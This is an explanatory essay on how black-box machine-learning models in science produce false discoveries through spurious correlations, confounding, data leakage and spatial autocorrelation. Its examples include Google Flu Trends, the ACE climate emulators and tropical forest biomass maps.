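# Why black-box machine learning produces false scientific discoveries

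## Black-box models in science and what counts as a false discovery

In scientific work, a black-box model is a machine-learning model that researchers fit to data without using any scientific theory in its design or training, and whose inner workings they cannot interpret as an explanation. Such models forecast weather, predict river flow and estimate lake temperatures, often faster than older methods and sometimes more accurately. They can also pass their developers' tests and still be wrong about nature. Researchers disagree about how often this happens, why it happens, and whether adding scientific knowledge to the models prevents it.

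### How a model learns from data

*Knowledge-guided Machine Learning* (Karpatne, Jia and Kumar, 2024), a survey of ways to combine scientific knowledge with data, uses a lake to explain scientific modelling. The inputs are quantities that affect the lake and are fairly easy to observe, such as air temperature and the nutrients that wash in from farmland. The outputs are the resulting water temperature, dissolved oxygen and chlorophyll. These are harder to measure, so records of them are usually short and patchy.

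Suppose a modeller has $n$ days of records, with inputs $x_i$ and a measured water temperature $y_i$ for day $i$. A neural network is a function $f_\theta$ whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers $\theta$, the weights, of which there may be millions. Training begins with arbitrary weights. The program predicts each day's temperature, compares the predictions with the measurements and computes a loss, a single number for how bad the misses are. It then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. With squared error as the loss, the modeller is looking for

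$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f_{\theta}(x_i)-y_i\big)^2,$$

the weights that make the average squared error as small as possible. Heat and the conservation of energy appear nowhere in this expression. If a pattern lowers the loss, training favours it, whether or not the pattern has anything to do with how lakes work.

A flexible network can get the training loss close to zero by memorising the records, including their noise. Modellers therefore fit the weights on a training set and measure the error on a held-out test set. The test error is a fair estimate of future performance only if future cases come from the same probability distribution as the test cases. That condition may fail from the start for a lake that is warming, or for a second lake with no sensors in it. Karpatne, Jia and Kumar describe an important goal of scientific modelling as understanding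 systems in such unseen scenarios, where inputs and responses follow distributions different from those in the data.

### Models built from equations

A process-based model of the same lake starts instead with scientific equations, such as those for the conservation of mass and energy, and a computer solves them to track the state of the lake through time. Some numbers still have to come from observation. The General Lake Model, a widely used program of this type, has parameters such as water clarity that users tune for every lake. But the equations should hold in any lake and any year, so modellers expect such a program to extrapolate.

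Process-based models often fall short of that expectation. The version of the General Lake Model that covers water quality has several hundred parameters to calibrate, and most lakes have few observations to calibrate them with. It models heat well but is much weaker on oxygen, organic matter and algae, because scientists understand those processes less well and fill the gaps with loosely justified equations. Process-based models are also slow. Karpatne, Jia and Kumar claim only that these models still give scientifically consistent answers when they are wrong, whereas a black-box model used outside the range of its data can be inaccurate, nonsensical and highly confident at the same time.

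In weather and climate research, the two approaches are not clearly separate because of where the training data come from. To fill gaps in weather observations, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a modern forecasting model over past decades and repeatedly corrects its short-range forecasts with the observations from that time. The result is a reanalysis, a gridded reconstruction of past weather, which ECMWF's *Fact sheet* describes as built on a "physically consistent blend" of forecast and observation. Data-driven weather models around the world have been trained on ECMWF's fifth-generation reanalysis, ERA5, according to its *Reanalysis* (2026).

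An emulator is a learned model that imitates a physics-based model or a reanalysis with less computation. Many AI weather models are emulators. A network trained on ERA5 may contain no equations of motion, but its training data are a physics-based model's reconstruction of the weather, which includes that model's physics and some of its errors. This makes it harder to count AI forecasting as a win for data over theory.

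### Predicting well and being right

A model can predict accurately without making true claims about nature. Hogg and Villar (2024), in *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?*, explain this by comparing what machine learning and physics treat as real. In machine learning, only the data exist, and a model is good if it does well on held-out data. It doesn't matter if two networks with quite different weights give the same predictions. In physics, the valuable things are mostly unobservable, such as forces, energies and the interior of the Sun. Their best example is planetary motion. They say Ptolemy's Earth-centred model predicted held-out data as accurately as Kepler's ellipses did, so a test set could not have decided between them. Astronomers preferred Kepler's model because it fitted with heliocentrism and, later, with Newtonian gravity.

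Hogg and Villar use a deliberately strict notion of understanding and set aside engineering questions such as where to look for uranium, conceding that this is "a bit unfair". A sailor, for example, can use a forecast of tomorrow's wind without having a theory of it. They also think machine learning is valuable within science, for instance to represent background signals that a researcher wants to remove but doesn't need to explain. However, they worry that replacing physical simulations with emulators amplifies confirmation bias, the tendency to find what one already believed.

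A black-box model can predict well without anyone making a false discovery. The risk arises when someone treats its patterns or outputs as knowledge of the world, which can go wrong in three distinct ways.

A *spurious relation* is an apparent connection that is not real. Suppose the lake model includes a daily count of boats as an input. Sunshine brings out boats and also warms the water, so the count will improve the model's predictions. A researcher who concludes from this that boats warm lakes has made a false discovery, even though the model is accurate.

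A *forbidden prediction* is an output that breaks a known law, such as a prediction that a lake will gain more heat in a week than the sun, the air and the inflowing streams deliver. Researchers can reject such a prediction by arithmetic alone, without measuring the lake's temperature.

A *failed extrapolation* is a wrong prediction about conditions the training data did not cover, such as a summer hotter than any on record. It need not violate any scientific law, and the relation behind it may be real within the range the data covered. Only observations from the new conditions, or a theory we have reason to trust there, can reveal the error.

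One model can make all these mistakes at once, but they need different remedies. For example, a model that relies on boats will also extrapolate badly to the year the marina closes. An energy-balance check can catch physically impossible predictions about the lake, but it won't stop the model from relying on boats.

### "The end of theory" and the reply

In *The End of Theory*, Chris Anderson (2008), then editor in chief of *Wired*, argued that the scientific method of hypothesis, model and test was becoming obsolete. He said Google had conquered advertising with applied mathematics and no theory of why one web page was better than another, and that science could do the same. "Correlation is enough," he wrote. His main scientific example was the geneticist J. Craig Venter, who sequenced DNA from seawater and air and found thousands of unknown species. Venter could say almost nothing about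 how these organisms looked or lived; he knew only that their sequences were unlike any others in the database. This was a real achievement, but it is an odd example for Anderson's thesis, because inferring a new species from an unfamiliar sequence relies on a good deal of biology.

Anderson also credited Peter Norvig, Google's research director, with saying that people can increasingly succeed without models. Norvig replied in *All we want are the facts, ma'am* that he never said this and thinks it is silly, and that Anderson later told him "I was going for a reaction." Norvig argues that large datasets allow new kinds of models and that every use of data assumes some theory. Even a forecast from 1,000 coin flips assumes that the future will resemble the past and that the price of gold does not affect the coin.

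*Theory-guided Data Science* (Karpatne, Atluri and colleagues, 2016) gave the fullest early explanation from within data science of why black-box methods have been less successful in science than in commerce. Its cautionary example is Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza from search queries. The paper gives two reasons. First, scientific problems have many variables and few representative samples, whereas translation and image recognition had billions of examples, and the patterns among the variables change over time. A relation can therefore look good in training and testing and then fail. Second, a company can settle for a model that works, but a scientist has to turn the pattern into a theory that others can build on, and a slightly more accurate model with no mechanism does not allow that.

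Their proposal is to change what counts as a good model:

$$\text{Performance} \propto \text{Accuracy} + \text{Simplicity} + \text{Consistency}.$$

The first two terms are standard statistics. A very flexible family of models can come close to the truth on average, but a small change in the training sample can produce a very different fitted model. Statisticians call this low bias and high variance. A simple family is more stable but systematically wrong. The new term, consistency, means agreement with known science. Discarding every candidate that contradicts established principles makes the remaining candidates vary less from sample to sample, and the truth should still be among them.

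The argument depends on that last step, which holds only where the science is right. It is safe to discard models that create energy from nothing, but discarding models that disagree with a rough equation for algal growth might eliminate the correct one. The formula is also more a slogan than a measure, because it doesn't weight its terms or provide a way to accept a little inconsistency in exchange for a lot of accuracy.

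### Can enough data replace theory?

A serious case exists on the other side, and it does not depend on Anderson's rhetoric. Pereira (2009), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, summarised an argument he had made with Alon Halevy and Norvig: researchers should stop trying to write extremely elegant theories and make use of data instead. Ten years later the computer scientist Rich Sutton gave the idea its best-known form. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, went through chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision and found one pattern. Researchers built in human knowledge, which helped for a while, and then general methods with far more computation overtook them. He names symmetries among the things not to build in. That is a direct challenge to physics-minded modellers, who regard symmetries as facts about the world. (His own account of vision concedes that modern networks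 keep "certain kinds of invariances".)

Karpatne, Jia and Kumar argue that science cannot copy the strategy because its data will never cover the full range of cases. Lakes differ from one another, processes interact across scales, and unknown factors confound the data. The evidence on this claim is mixed.

Aurora, a model of the atmosphere and oceans with 1.3 billion parameters, is probably the best evidence that training on varied data helps a great deal. Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024), in *A Foundation Model for the Earth System*, trained it on more than a million hours of data and then adapted it to particular tasks. Adding more diverse datasets steadily improved its results, especially for extreme values, and each tenfold increase in model size improved them by about 6%. It beat leading physics-based models on 92% of targets in ten-day, high-resolution weather forecasting. But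 the initial training data were forecasts, analyses, reanalyses and climate simulations, all produced by physics-based models, so Aurora is weaker evidence about whether these results were possible without the physics.

Models that learn from observations come closer to testing that. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) presents a way to make regional forecasts directly from local observations, but acknowledges that existing end-to-end systems driven by observations trail operational physics-based ones by a significant margin. Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis* describes ECMWF work in which an observation-driven model learned the proper balance between winds and pressure patterns, with upper-level wind errors close to ERA5's. The model also made the air too humid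 over the poles and in the stratosphere. A network can evidently learn a fair amount of physics from observations, but unevenly. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) credits ERA5 with much of the field's rapid advance, but adds raw observations to get around the known biases of such analyses.

Chemistry has the same dispute over whether to build physics into a model. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026) reviews networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces between them. Some have rotational symmetry built in, so that turning a molecule turns the predicted forces with it. These networks learn from fewer examples, but much of that advantage often disappears after accounting for their extra parameters. However, networks that predict forces directly, without deriving them from an energy, risk breaking energy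 conservation and destabilising simulations. More data alone does not solve the problem either, since models trained on 400,000 carefully chosen examples matched or beat models trained on a set 250 times larger. The review leaves open whether built-in physics still helps at extreme scale. For networks trained across many physical systems, *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) reports that richer training mixtures raised accuracy in targeted regions but still left large gaps when several conditions shifted together.

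### Whether any model is free of theory

In *The Immortal Science of ML*, the philosopher Mel Andrews (2025) objects to how the whole debate is framed. Andrews argues that no machine learning is theory-free, because it is a form of induction, and inferring a general rule from cases always requires assumptions that the cases do not supply. The "no free lunch" theorems support this view by showing that no learning algorithm beats any other when performance is averaged evenly over all possible worlds. A method that works must therefore suit the regularities of our world.

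Andrews supports the argument with two cases. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has a lot of biology built into it. Its inputs include evolutionary comparisons between related proteins, its architecture was made for the task, and its loss terms penalise impossible bond geometry. By contrast, a popular method for analysing gene activity in single cells reduces thousands of dimensions to a two-dimensional picture, and its users promote it as free of human bias. When the computational biologists Tara Chari and Lior Pachter applied part of this method to a shape they already knew, the picture hid the real structure and showed groupings that did not exist.

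Two cases cannot show that theory made the difference. Andrews also defines "theory" broadly, to include any prior conception of the subject, even the choice of what to measure. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that learning requires some assumption, but a preference for smooth functions would qualify, so the assumption need not come from the laws of thermodynamics. These arguments therefore leave open whether a lake model should conserve energy.

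The argument weakens the idea that black boxes err in a new way. Andrews compares today's claims with older ones about regression and principal component analysis, a method for compressing many variables into a few. Users of those methods also believed they were approaching the data without theory. If the comparison holds, black boxes produce the same kind of errors as ordinary statistics. The boat count would mislead a researcher using regression just as it misleads one using a neural network, and in both cases someone has to ask why boats and warm water go together. The practical difference is that a researcher can see the boat count and its coefficient in a regression on five variables, but may never learn that it mattered in a network with a billion weights.

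## How spurious correlations are learned

A model can learn a spurious correlation by chance or through confounding. If a researcher or a training program tries enough predictors on a small dataset, some of them will match the outcome by accident. In confounding, a third factor drives two quantities and makes them move together. Sunshine, for example, warms the water and brings out boats, so boats and warm water tend to appear together. More data gets rid of accidental matches but not confounded ones, because the confounded association is real even though neither quantity causes the other.

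### The best match among many noise predictors

Suppose a researcher has 25 independent measurements of algae in a lake and 1,000 candidate predictors that are all pure noise. Each predictor's true correlation with the algae is zero, but its correlation $r$ in a sample of 25 will land somewhat above or below that. The statistician R. A. Fisher found a transformation that makes the scatter easy to calculate:

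$$z=\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}.$$

For unrelated quantities, $z$ approximately follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, where $n$ is the number of independent samples. With $n=25$, the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{22}\approx 0.213$.

The researcher keeps only the strongest match, so what matters is the largest $z$ of the 1,000, ignoring its sign. If each predictor has probability $p$ of exceeding some threshold, all 1,000 stay below it with probability $(1-p)^{1000}$. This equals one half when $p\approx 0.0007$, which for a normal distribution puts the threshold at 3.39 standard deviations. The typical winner therefore has

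$$z\approx 3.39\times 0.213\approx 0.72,\qquad r=\tanh(0.72)\approx 0.62,$$

where tanh reverses Fisher's transformation. With 10,000 noise predictors the threshold moves out to 3.98 standard deviations and the winner's correlation rises to about 0.69. Anyone who saw only the winner would think it accounted for almost half of the variation in algae.

The size of the largest spurious correlation depends much more on the number of samples than on the number of predictors. With 1,000 independent samples, the best of 1,000 noise predictors has a correlation of only about 0.11 with the outcome.

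Training a neural network is a more powerful search than testing predictors one at a time because it can also combine them, even though it involves no explicit list of tests. For example, a constant plus a weighted sum of 24 noise predictors is enough to fit 25 samples exactly.

### Why related samples make it worse

The $n$ in the formula is the number of independent samples, which may be far smaller than the number of rows in the dataset. Duplicating all 25 rows of the lake data would leave every correlation unchanged, but a researcher who then entered $n=50$ would conclude that a correlation of 0.62 is a one-in-a-million event for a single predictor, instead of about one in 1,400.

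Real data contain observations that nearly duplicate each other, such as those from neighbouring sites or successive years. If a predictor and an outcome each correlate at about 0.65 with their own values from the previous year, 25 years of data carry roughly as much information about the correlation between them as ten independent samples. Among 1,000 such predictors that are pure noise, the strongest correlation with the outcome will typically exceed 0.85.

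A well-documented case comes from research on climate sensitivity, the eventual global warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Climate models disagree about its value, so researchers look for a feature of today's climate that differs between the high-sensitivity and low-sensitivity models. They could then measure that feature in the real world to see which models to believe. Caldwell, Bretherton and colleagues automated this search in *Statistical significance of climate sensitivity predictors obtained by data mining* (2014). They computed averages, year-to-year variability and seasonal swings of 48 variables from 28 climate models, for many latitude bands, seasons and heights. This gave them 41,741 candidate predictors and 28 samples.

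The search found more candidates that correlated with sensitivity more strongly than 0.7 than did 95% of trials in which the team replaced the sensitivities with random numbers, but the comparison was unfair. The 28 models were not independent, since modelling groups share code and ideas. The random trials gave every model its own unrelated value, even when two models were nearly the same, so they produced too few chance matches.

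When the team dropped several of the most closely related models, the number of strong correlations hardly changed, which suggested that the collection held about 24 independent models. Reducing the sample size from 28 to 24 was enough to make the result only borderline significant. With a more careful method, which rebuilt the data from statistically independent combinations of models, the result was not significant however many independent models the team assumed, so chance could explain all 41,741 relationships.

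Related predictors make one chance correlation look like a large body of agreeing evidence. If tropical air temperature happens to correlate with sensitivity, so will the many other tropical variables that follow it. In this case, removing redundant predictors reduced the number of strong correlations but did not change the conclusion about significance, which depended on how closely related the models were.

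The same problem arises when ecologists predict where a species can live by relating recorded sightings to climate and terrain. Fourcade and colleagues (2018), in *Paintings predict the distribution of species*, did this for 509 European species, then repeated it with paintings in place of the environmental data. *A modern method of multiple working hypotheses to improve inference in ecology* reproduces their workflow, in which they projected 20 paintings, including John Singer Sargent's *Blonde Model*, onto a map of Europe and its surroundings, sampled the image at each location, and used 20 real variables for comparison. Most of the painting models scored well on standard evaluation measures, and some scored better than the models built on real variables, for example for the land snail *Candidula unifasciata*.

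Twenty predictors is not many, so the problem here is mainly that the samples are related. Paintings and species' ranges both consist of patches, so a flexible model can combine 20 paintings to roughly outline a range. Hundreds of sightings within one patch then count as hundreds of successes. On average, scores were better at distinguishing real variables from paintings when the researchers tested the models in areas away from the training data. The result shows that a good score on the usual kind of test is very weak evidence that climate is relevant to snails, though climate may still matter to them.

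### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google engineers tried to estimate flu activity from web searches, one to two weeks ahead of reports from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They chose the searches without using any knowledge of influenza. They tested each of the 50 million most common US queries separately, in each of nine regions, for how well its weekly frequency matched the CDC's percentage of doctor visits for flu-like illness. This meant fitting 450 million small models. They ranked the queries by average correlation (after applying Fisher's transformation), added them together from the top of the list, and found that the sum of the first 45 worked best.

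The final model fitted 1,152 data points, 128 weeks in each of the nine regions. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.90 with the CDC's figures in the training period and 0.97 in 42 later weeks the engineers had held back. One warning sign was that "high school basketball" ranked among the top 100 queries, since basketball season coincides with flu season. The engineers left such terms out.

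The problem was worse than critics often suggest when they compare the 50 million candidate queries with the 1,152 data points, because the points were not independent. If they had been, the best of 50 million noise queries would have reached a correlation of only about 0.17. For noise to reach 0.9, the dataset would have needed to contain only about 20 independent samples. The actual number was probably closer to 20 than to 1,152, because the nine regions went through the same few winters and each week resembled the one before. Any query that rose in winter and fell in spring would therefore have come close to a good match. The later weeks held back for testing included another ordinary winter, so winter queries matched those weeks too.

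The system then missed the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, which began outside the normal flu season. Google revised the model that year, but the new version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. Its estimates were more than 50% too high in the 2011–12 season, and in February 2013 it predicted more than double the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness that the CDC reported. A simple projection from old CDC reports and the time of year did better, with an average error of 0.311 against 0.486 for Google. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232, so the searches did contain real information about flu.

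Karpatne and colleagues attribute the failure to training data from the first few years, which did not represent later years. Google may have caused part of the difference. In June 2011 it began suggesting additional search terms to users, and in February 2012 it began returning possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough". Both features could increase flu-related searches without an increase in flu. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell closely with the model's errors. A scare in the news is a less convincing explanation, because it would not last two years and the system had withstood earlier scares.

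It is plausible, but not settled, that the search engine caused the errors. The evidence is correlations between search terms and errors, and the people who found them could not check them against the model because Google never published its 45 queries.

### Confounding by a shared cause or trend

Winter is a confounder in the flu example because it brings both influenza and basketball. Data from more winters would only confirm the association between them. Basketball searches will keep predicting flu well until the two stop coinciding, such as during a spring pandemic.

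Shared trends produce spurious correlations in the same way, and they are common in environmental records. If a steady rise accounts for 80% of the variation in each of two series, and the series have nothing else in common, their correlation will be about 0.8. Global temperature has risen along with carbon dioxide and the number of mobile phones, though of the two, only carbon dioxide warms the planet. A model that receives both as inputs can use either to lower its loss when predicting temperature.

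Both of the correlated quantities can be real causes, as in ACE, a family of atmosphere emulators from the Allen Institute for AI. The user supplies observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice, and the emulator simulates the atmosphere above them. ACE2-ERA5, trained on the ERA5 reanalysis, also received the carbon dioxide concentration and reproduced the historical warming. The developers removed carbon dioxide from the inputs of the later ACE2.1-ERA5 to meet the rules of AIMIP, a comparison of AI climate models. The organisers had banned it because a network can infer the date from its steady rise and learn when individual events happened, such as major El Niños. Without it, the emulator underestimated the warming trend even in the years it had trained on. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) gives the missing input as the likely reason, since carbon dioxide and warming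 are strongly correlated in the record.

Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* that physics-based models reproduce the historical warming from observed ocean temperatures even with carbon dioxide held at its pre-industrial level. A warmer ocean warms the land by sending warmer, moister air over it. Ocean temperatures should therefore have been enough for ACE2-ERA5 to get the trend right, but it apparently did so partly by using carbon dioxide as a stand-in for this process.

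ACE2.1-ERA5 also had a shorter training period and handled near-surface temperature differently, so changing one input to a single trained model gives better evidence than comparing the two versions. McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5*, ran a newer version with observed ocean temperatures but carbon dioxide fixed at its 1940 value. The warming trend for 1980–2019 fell to roughly half of the real one. They judge this drop too large to be physical and conclude that the model uses carbon dioxide as a shortcut. The same model did much better in the stratosphere, where carbon dioxide is the main cause of cooling. The cooling there disappeared when they held carbon dioxide constant.

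Some algebra shows why the historical record allows this mistake. Suppose that near-surface warming $T$ depends on ocean warming $S$ and on carbon dioxide $C$:

$$T=\alpha S+\beta C.$$

If the two causes have risen together, so that $C\approx kS$, then

$$T\approx(\alpha+\beta k)\,S,$$

and the record determines only the sum $\alpha+\beta k$. Choose units in which $k=1$ and the sum is 1. A model with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ fits the past exactly as well as one with $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=1$, but if carbon dioxide stays fixed while the ocean warms, the first predicts the full warming and the second predicts none. ACE2.5-ERA5 behaves roughly like an even split.

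The actual record is a little more informative than this, because ocean temperature also rises and falls with El Niño, while annual carbon dioxide only rises. In principle, those fluctuations could reveal the ocean's separate effect. But a temporary, regional warming of the Pacific may not affect the land the way decades of worldwide warming do, and a flexible network can learn a different response to each.

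The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2026), in *AI and climate modeling update*, says that such emulators are not learning physics but "learning correlations which they assume persist". That fits ACE's land temperatures, but seems too sweeping given the result for the stratosphere. Not every network fails in this way. Yermakov and colleagues note that three other AI models captured most of the warming trend without carbon dioxide. In *ACE2* (2024), which introduced the emulator's second generation, a version trained on a physics-based model's output without carbon dioxide underestimated the trend only somewhat. A user cannot tell from a low loss on historical data whether a model will fail in this way.

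### What helps, and the limits of each remedy

The simplest protection against chance correlations is to choose the hypothesis before looking at the data. With 25 independent samples, a predictor chosen in advance needs a correlation of about 0.40 to be significant at the usual 5% level. After a search through 1,000 predictors, the standard correction divides the 5% by 1,000, which raises the required correlation to about 0.7. A predictor whose true correlation is 0.5 would reach the lower threshold about 70% of the time and the higher one less than 10% of the time. Correcting for the number of tests therefore removes most false discoveries but also many true ones.

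Caldwell and colleagues make the same distinction. They say a simple t test is sufficient if a physical explanation prompted the test, but statistics is much less able to separate real relationships from accidents if the explanation came after the correlation. They still regard their list of strong correlations as a good starting point for finding real relationships. They also want any proposed predictor to keep working in other collections of climate models. They mention that relative humidity in certain regions predicted climate sensitivity in one generation of models but failed in the next.

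Both remedies depend on an honest record of what researchers predicted and tested. It is easy to think of a physical explanation for a correlation after seeing it, and even a theory chosen in advance can be wrong. A correction requires knowing the number of tests and the number of independent samples, and the result in the climate-model case depended on whether there were 28 or 24 such samples. Nobody can say how many hypotheses were tried in training a neural network. These corrections also don't help with confounded correlations, which aren't due to chance.

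Causal methods try to compare cases that differ in the suspected cause but are otherwise alike. In the lake example, a researcher could compare days with equal sunshine and different numbers of boats. This works only if someone recorded the sunshine and there are no other confounders, and the data alone cannot establish that there are none. The researcher could also compare weekends with weekdays. People take their boats out on Saturdays for reasons unrelated to the weather, so if the boat count jumps every weekend and the water temperature doesn't, the boats are not warming the lake. The climate record has no comparable variation in carbon dioxide, unrelated to other influences on temperature. Researchers in other fields often remove the trend from both series, but here the trend is what they want to explain.

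An intervention is more reliable, because the experimenter sets the suspected cause and so breaks its correlation with other possible causes. No one can do this to the Earth's atmosphere on demand, so modellers do it in simulations. Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, ran nine five-year simulations with a physics-based model called SHiELD. The ocean warmed by 1 °C a year in every run, while carbon dioxide jumped every 30 days to a new random value between a quarter and four times a central concentration. They then trained a new version of ACE on these runs and more conventional simulations.

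The earlier ACE2-SHiELD warmed by only about 0.3 °C between 1980 and 2020 when carbon dioxide stayed fixed. The new version matched SHiELD in that test. It also passed a harder test, in which the ocean was 4 °C warmer and carbon dioxide followed its historical path. Its temperature response typically differed from SHiELD's by 0.22 °C, whereas ACE2-SHiELD predicted cooling over land. The new version needed less training data than its predecessors, with 90 simulated years compared with about 132 for ACE2-SHiELD.

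A version trained on the same number of years of data without the random runs did reasonably well near the surface in the fixed-carbon-dioxide test but was clearly worse in the more extreme tests, so the random runs seem to have let the emulator separate the two causes. But the experiment intervened on SHiELD, not on nature. If SHiELD gets the effect of carbon dioxide on clouds wrong, an emulator trained this way will learn the same error.

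Other teams try to discourage shortcuts while training only on historical data. Yermakov and colleagues hid a random selection of up to 20 inputs at each training step to keep the network from relying too heavily on any one of them. For 2015–2024, years outside the training data, this reduced the model's underestimate of the warming trend from 0.28 to 0.18 °C per decade. That error is still large, and the model's estimate of total water in the atmosphere got worse.

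*Counterfactual Predictions in Scientific Emulators Without Controlled Experiments* (2026) presents ReRoute, a method that adapts ACE2-ERA5 using only historical samples. After adaptation, holding carbon dioxide constant removed much less of the surface warming, as physics suggests it should. Nobody has observed an atmosphere in which the oceans warmed as they did after 1940 while carbon dioxide stayed constant, so the developers had to judge the result by whether its pattern made physical sense.

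## Why held-out tests miss the error

Google's flu model passed its held-out test because the test weeks covered another ordinary winter. Held-out scores can also mislead when information about the test cases reaches the model before the test, or when the test cases are near-copies of the training cases. Even a sound score means little if a much simpler model would have scored as well.

### Leakage

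Leakage occurs when a model receives information, in training or testing, that it would not have in real use. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, distinguish eight types. Each could happen with the lake model:

| Type of leakage | How it could happen with the lake model |
|---|---|
| No test set | The modeller scores the model on the days used to train it. |
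| Joint preprocessing | The modeller fills gaps in the records with averages over all days, including the test days. |
| Joint feature selection | The modeller picks the best predictors using all the data and splits the data afterwards. |
| Duplicates | A sensor logs one reading twice, and the copies land on opposite sides of the split. |
| Illegitimate inputs | The inputs include water density, which someone calculated from the water temperature. |
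| Temporal leakage | The model trains on 2015–2020 and "forecasts" 2012. |
| Non-independence | Readings from one afternoon appear in both sets, but the claim is about new days. |
| Sampling bias | All the test days are calm, but the claim is about the whole year. |

Joint feature selection looks especially harmless. If a researcher picks the best of 1,000 noise predictors using all 25 lake samples and only then sets five samples aside, that predictor will tend to do well on those five because the researcher used them to choose it. Illegitimate inputs are harder to define because recognising them requires knowledge of the subject. One medical model predicted high blood pressure from inputs that included whether the patient took drugs for it. Sampling bias is leakage only in a broader sense than usual, since no test data reach the model. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it also makes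 the score higher than the model would get on the cases the scientific claim is about.

They also explain why science is more exposed to this error than other uses of machine learning. In a modelling contest, an outside organiser keeps the test data secret. A company can release a model on a small scale and see whether it works. A scientist usually has the whole dataset from the start, and the test score is itself the evidence for the claim.

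Kapoor and Narayanan originally counted 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields. The running list in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, last updated in May 2024, has 648 papers in 30 fields, drawn from 41 reviews. These totals are a minimum because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code. They are also a poor guide to how common leakage is, because the list includes only reviews that found errors. Where reviewers gave the number of papers they examined, the affected share ranged from 18 of 122 in a neuroimaging review to 17 of 17 in one on satellite imaging. Ecology has a single entry, covering three papers. The list's compilers add that an error of this kind leaves a claim without enough evidence but doesn't prove it wrong.

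Kapoor and Narayanan then measured the effect of leakage on one field, civil war prediction. Several papers had reported near-perfect results from complex models such as random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The older method, logistic regression, converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. Of 124 papers, 12 focused on prediction, used separate test data and shared their complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained errors, and these were the only four that claimed complex models were better than logistic regression. One team had filled in missing values in the training and test data together, two had misused a dataset whose missing values had already been filled in, and one had used inputs that were proxies for the outcome.

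The comparison used AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen case with a war above a randomly chosen case without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models had no advantage in three of the papers, and in the fourth their lead fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

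If errors had occurred in four of the 12 papers at random, they would have fallen in exactly those four about once in 500 times. Leakage is a much more likely explanation for the complex models' advantage. It helped logistic regression too, but complex models could exploit it more easily. Twelve papers cannot show that complex models are useless for social prediction in general. A test without leakage can also still be uninformative. Nine of the 12 papers compared models without any significance test or estimate of uncertainty. One test set contained only 11 outbreaks of war, and the model tested on it had an AUC of 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.95.

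### Spatial autocorrelation

In environmental data, the most troublesome type of leakage is non-independence, because it arises even when the modeller handles the data correctly. Two forest plots a kilometre apart share soil, rainfall and history, so they hold similar amounts of wood. Plots 500 km apart may have little in common. This tendency of nearby places to resemble each other is spatial autocorrelation. Statisticians measure it by taking all pairs of sites a distance $h$ apart and averaging half the squared difference between their values:

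$$\gamma(h)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{mean}\big[(z(s)-z(s'))^2\big].$$

This quantity starts small, rises with distance and then typically levels off. The distance at which it levels off is the range of autocorrelation. When two sites are farther apart than this range, the value at one no longer helps to predict the value at the other.

Suppose a modeller holds out a random tenth of the plots. Where plots are dense, nearly every held-out plot still has training plots nearby. A model that simply copied the nearest training value would make predictions that correlate with the truth at $\rho$, the correlation between neighbours. Its $R^2$, the squared correlation between predicted and observed values, would be $\rho^2$. If neighbours correlate at 0.73, copying achieves an $R^2$ of 0.53 without using any information about what makes forests grow. Copying fails 200 km from the nearest plot, which may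 be where someone needs the map.

Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, suspected that this had happened with maps of tropical forest biomass, the mass of living trees per hectare. Two widely used maps show opposite patterns across central Africa, although both did well in validation. The team repeated the usual procedure with unusually good field data, from logging inventories of 11.8 million trees in five countries. They trained a random forest to predict biomass in one-kilometre squares from 27 climate, terrain and soil variables and nine satellite measures of reflected light.

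They first tested it by ordinary cross-validation, dividing the data at random into ten parts, training on nine, testing on the tenth, and repeating until every part had served as the test. The $R^2$ was 0.53, with a typical error of 56.5 tonnes per hectare. They then grouped the squares into 44 geographic clusters, each up to 150 km across, and held out one whole cluster at a time. The $R^2$ fell to 0.14 and the error rose to 77.5 tonnes. Always guessing the average, without using any of the 36 variables, gave an error of 82 tonnes.

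A finer version of the test removed all training squares within a chosen distance of each test square. $R^2$ was 0.50 with no gap, about 0.15 with a gap of 50 km, and practically zero beyond 100 km, which is close to the 120 km range of autocorrelation in the biomass. The team had discarded test squares whose conditions fell outside the range of the remaining training data, so unfamiliar climates alone don't explain the decline, though new combinations of familiar conditions may have contributed.

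The random forest never received the location of any square, but it could still copy the neighbours because the mix of rainfall, elevation and reflected light indicates where a square is. When Ploton and colleagues trained another model to predict each square's coordinates from the same 36 variables, its typical error was only about 25 km. They also trained a random forest on only latitude and longitude, and it predicted biomass about as well as the full model at every gap they tried. A common diagnostic, checking whether a model's errors cluster on the map, did not reveal the problem.

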